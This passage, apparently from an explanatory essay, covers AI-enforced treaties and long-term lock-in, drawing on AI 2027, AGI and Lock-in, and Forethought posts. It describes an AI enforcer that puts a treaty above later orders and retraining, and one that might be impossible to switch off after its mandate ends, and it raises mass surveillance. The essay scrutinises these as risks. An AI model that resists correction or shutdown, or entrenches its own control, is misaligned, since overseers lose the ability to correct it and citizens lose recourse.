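The two men decline to write a scenario of their own because they believe that human and political choices could lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Their view is partly a recommendation about which future to choose. They also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. A bargain among states would be one of those social effects, which are harder to forecast than the technology.

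The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about how fast institutions change, so impressive new models cannot settle the argument. Governments' actions are better evidence, and so far they are mixed, with long delays in Albania and ambitious targets in the United Arab Emirates.

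*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets out important points on which the two camps agree. Both think that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, and that governments should not let current systems control their decisions. The *AI 2027* team would consider allowing this later, after rigorous proof that a system was aligned or under adequate control. If states followed this advice, their systems would have much less to bargain with.

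### Agreements that could last for millions of years

An enforcer that worked as intended could keep an agreement in force long after the people who made it had died. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution that ran on AGI and gave it the power to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They do not claim that this is likely.

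Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later officials interpret the rules differently. An AGI-run institution could preserve a digital mind that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. The institution could guard against damage by keeping copies of that mind in different places and following the majority. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of error, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent.

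A system's aims might also change as it learned. The institution could then start up a copy of the original system and ask for its judgement. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

A majority vote among copies corrects only random changes. If the original contained a mistake, or the same experience changed every copy in the same way, the copies could all agree on the wrong answer, as could ten governing systems with a shared blind spot. Finnveden and colleagues consider their argument about storing information solid but are less sure that an institution could keep its systems' aims stable.

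Such an enforcer could keep states from gaining by leaving a treaty, the problem that defeats most treaties. In the example of the ten monitoring stations, it could remove the 2.5-point gain by making every state contribute. It could also maintain a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect democratic elections.

Parties can make some agreements only before they know the outcome. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a 2026 post by finm for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning a race to superintelligence, and each would rather have half the gains for certain than gamble on all or nothing. They can agree beforehand to share the gains. Afterwards, the winner would no longer want such a deal, and could ignore one it had already made if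 nobody enforced it.

An enforcer would protect a bad agreement as firmly as a good one. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. If ten states protected a laboratory inspection rule in this way and the rule proved useless, their citizens would be stuck with it, including those born long after the signing. Enforcement could also be intrusive. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that a dominant institution would have the resources to have an AI system watch every person all the time, although they think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

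They suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made in ways its founders approved, such as by democratic vote. The vote would have to be free of the enforcer's influence, which would be hard to ensure if voters relied on that same AI system for advice.

An expiry date may offer less protection than it seems. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how leaders who secure power for a short time can use that time to extend it. Similarly, an enforcer with a ten-year mandate and control of most of the world's AI chips might be impossible to remove in the eleventh year. The expiry date would protect the public only if people kept a way to switch the enforcer off without its help.

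The argument for extreme durability also assumes a single institution with no serious military or economic rival. A reader of MacAskill's essay suggested that if several institutions with conflicting values competed, the outcome might keep changing. An agreement among ten states that left out strong countries would probably not last for millions of years. A member that came to regret joining could look to those countries for help.
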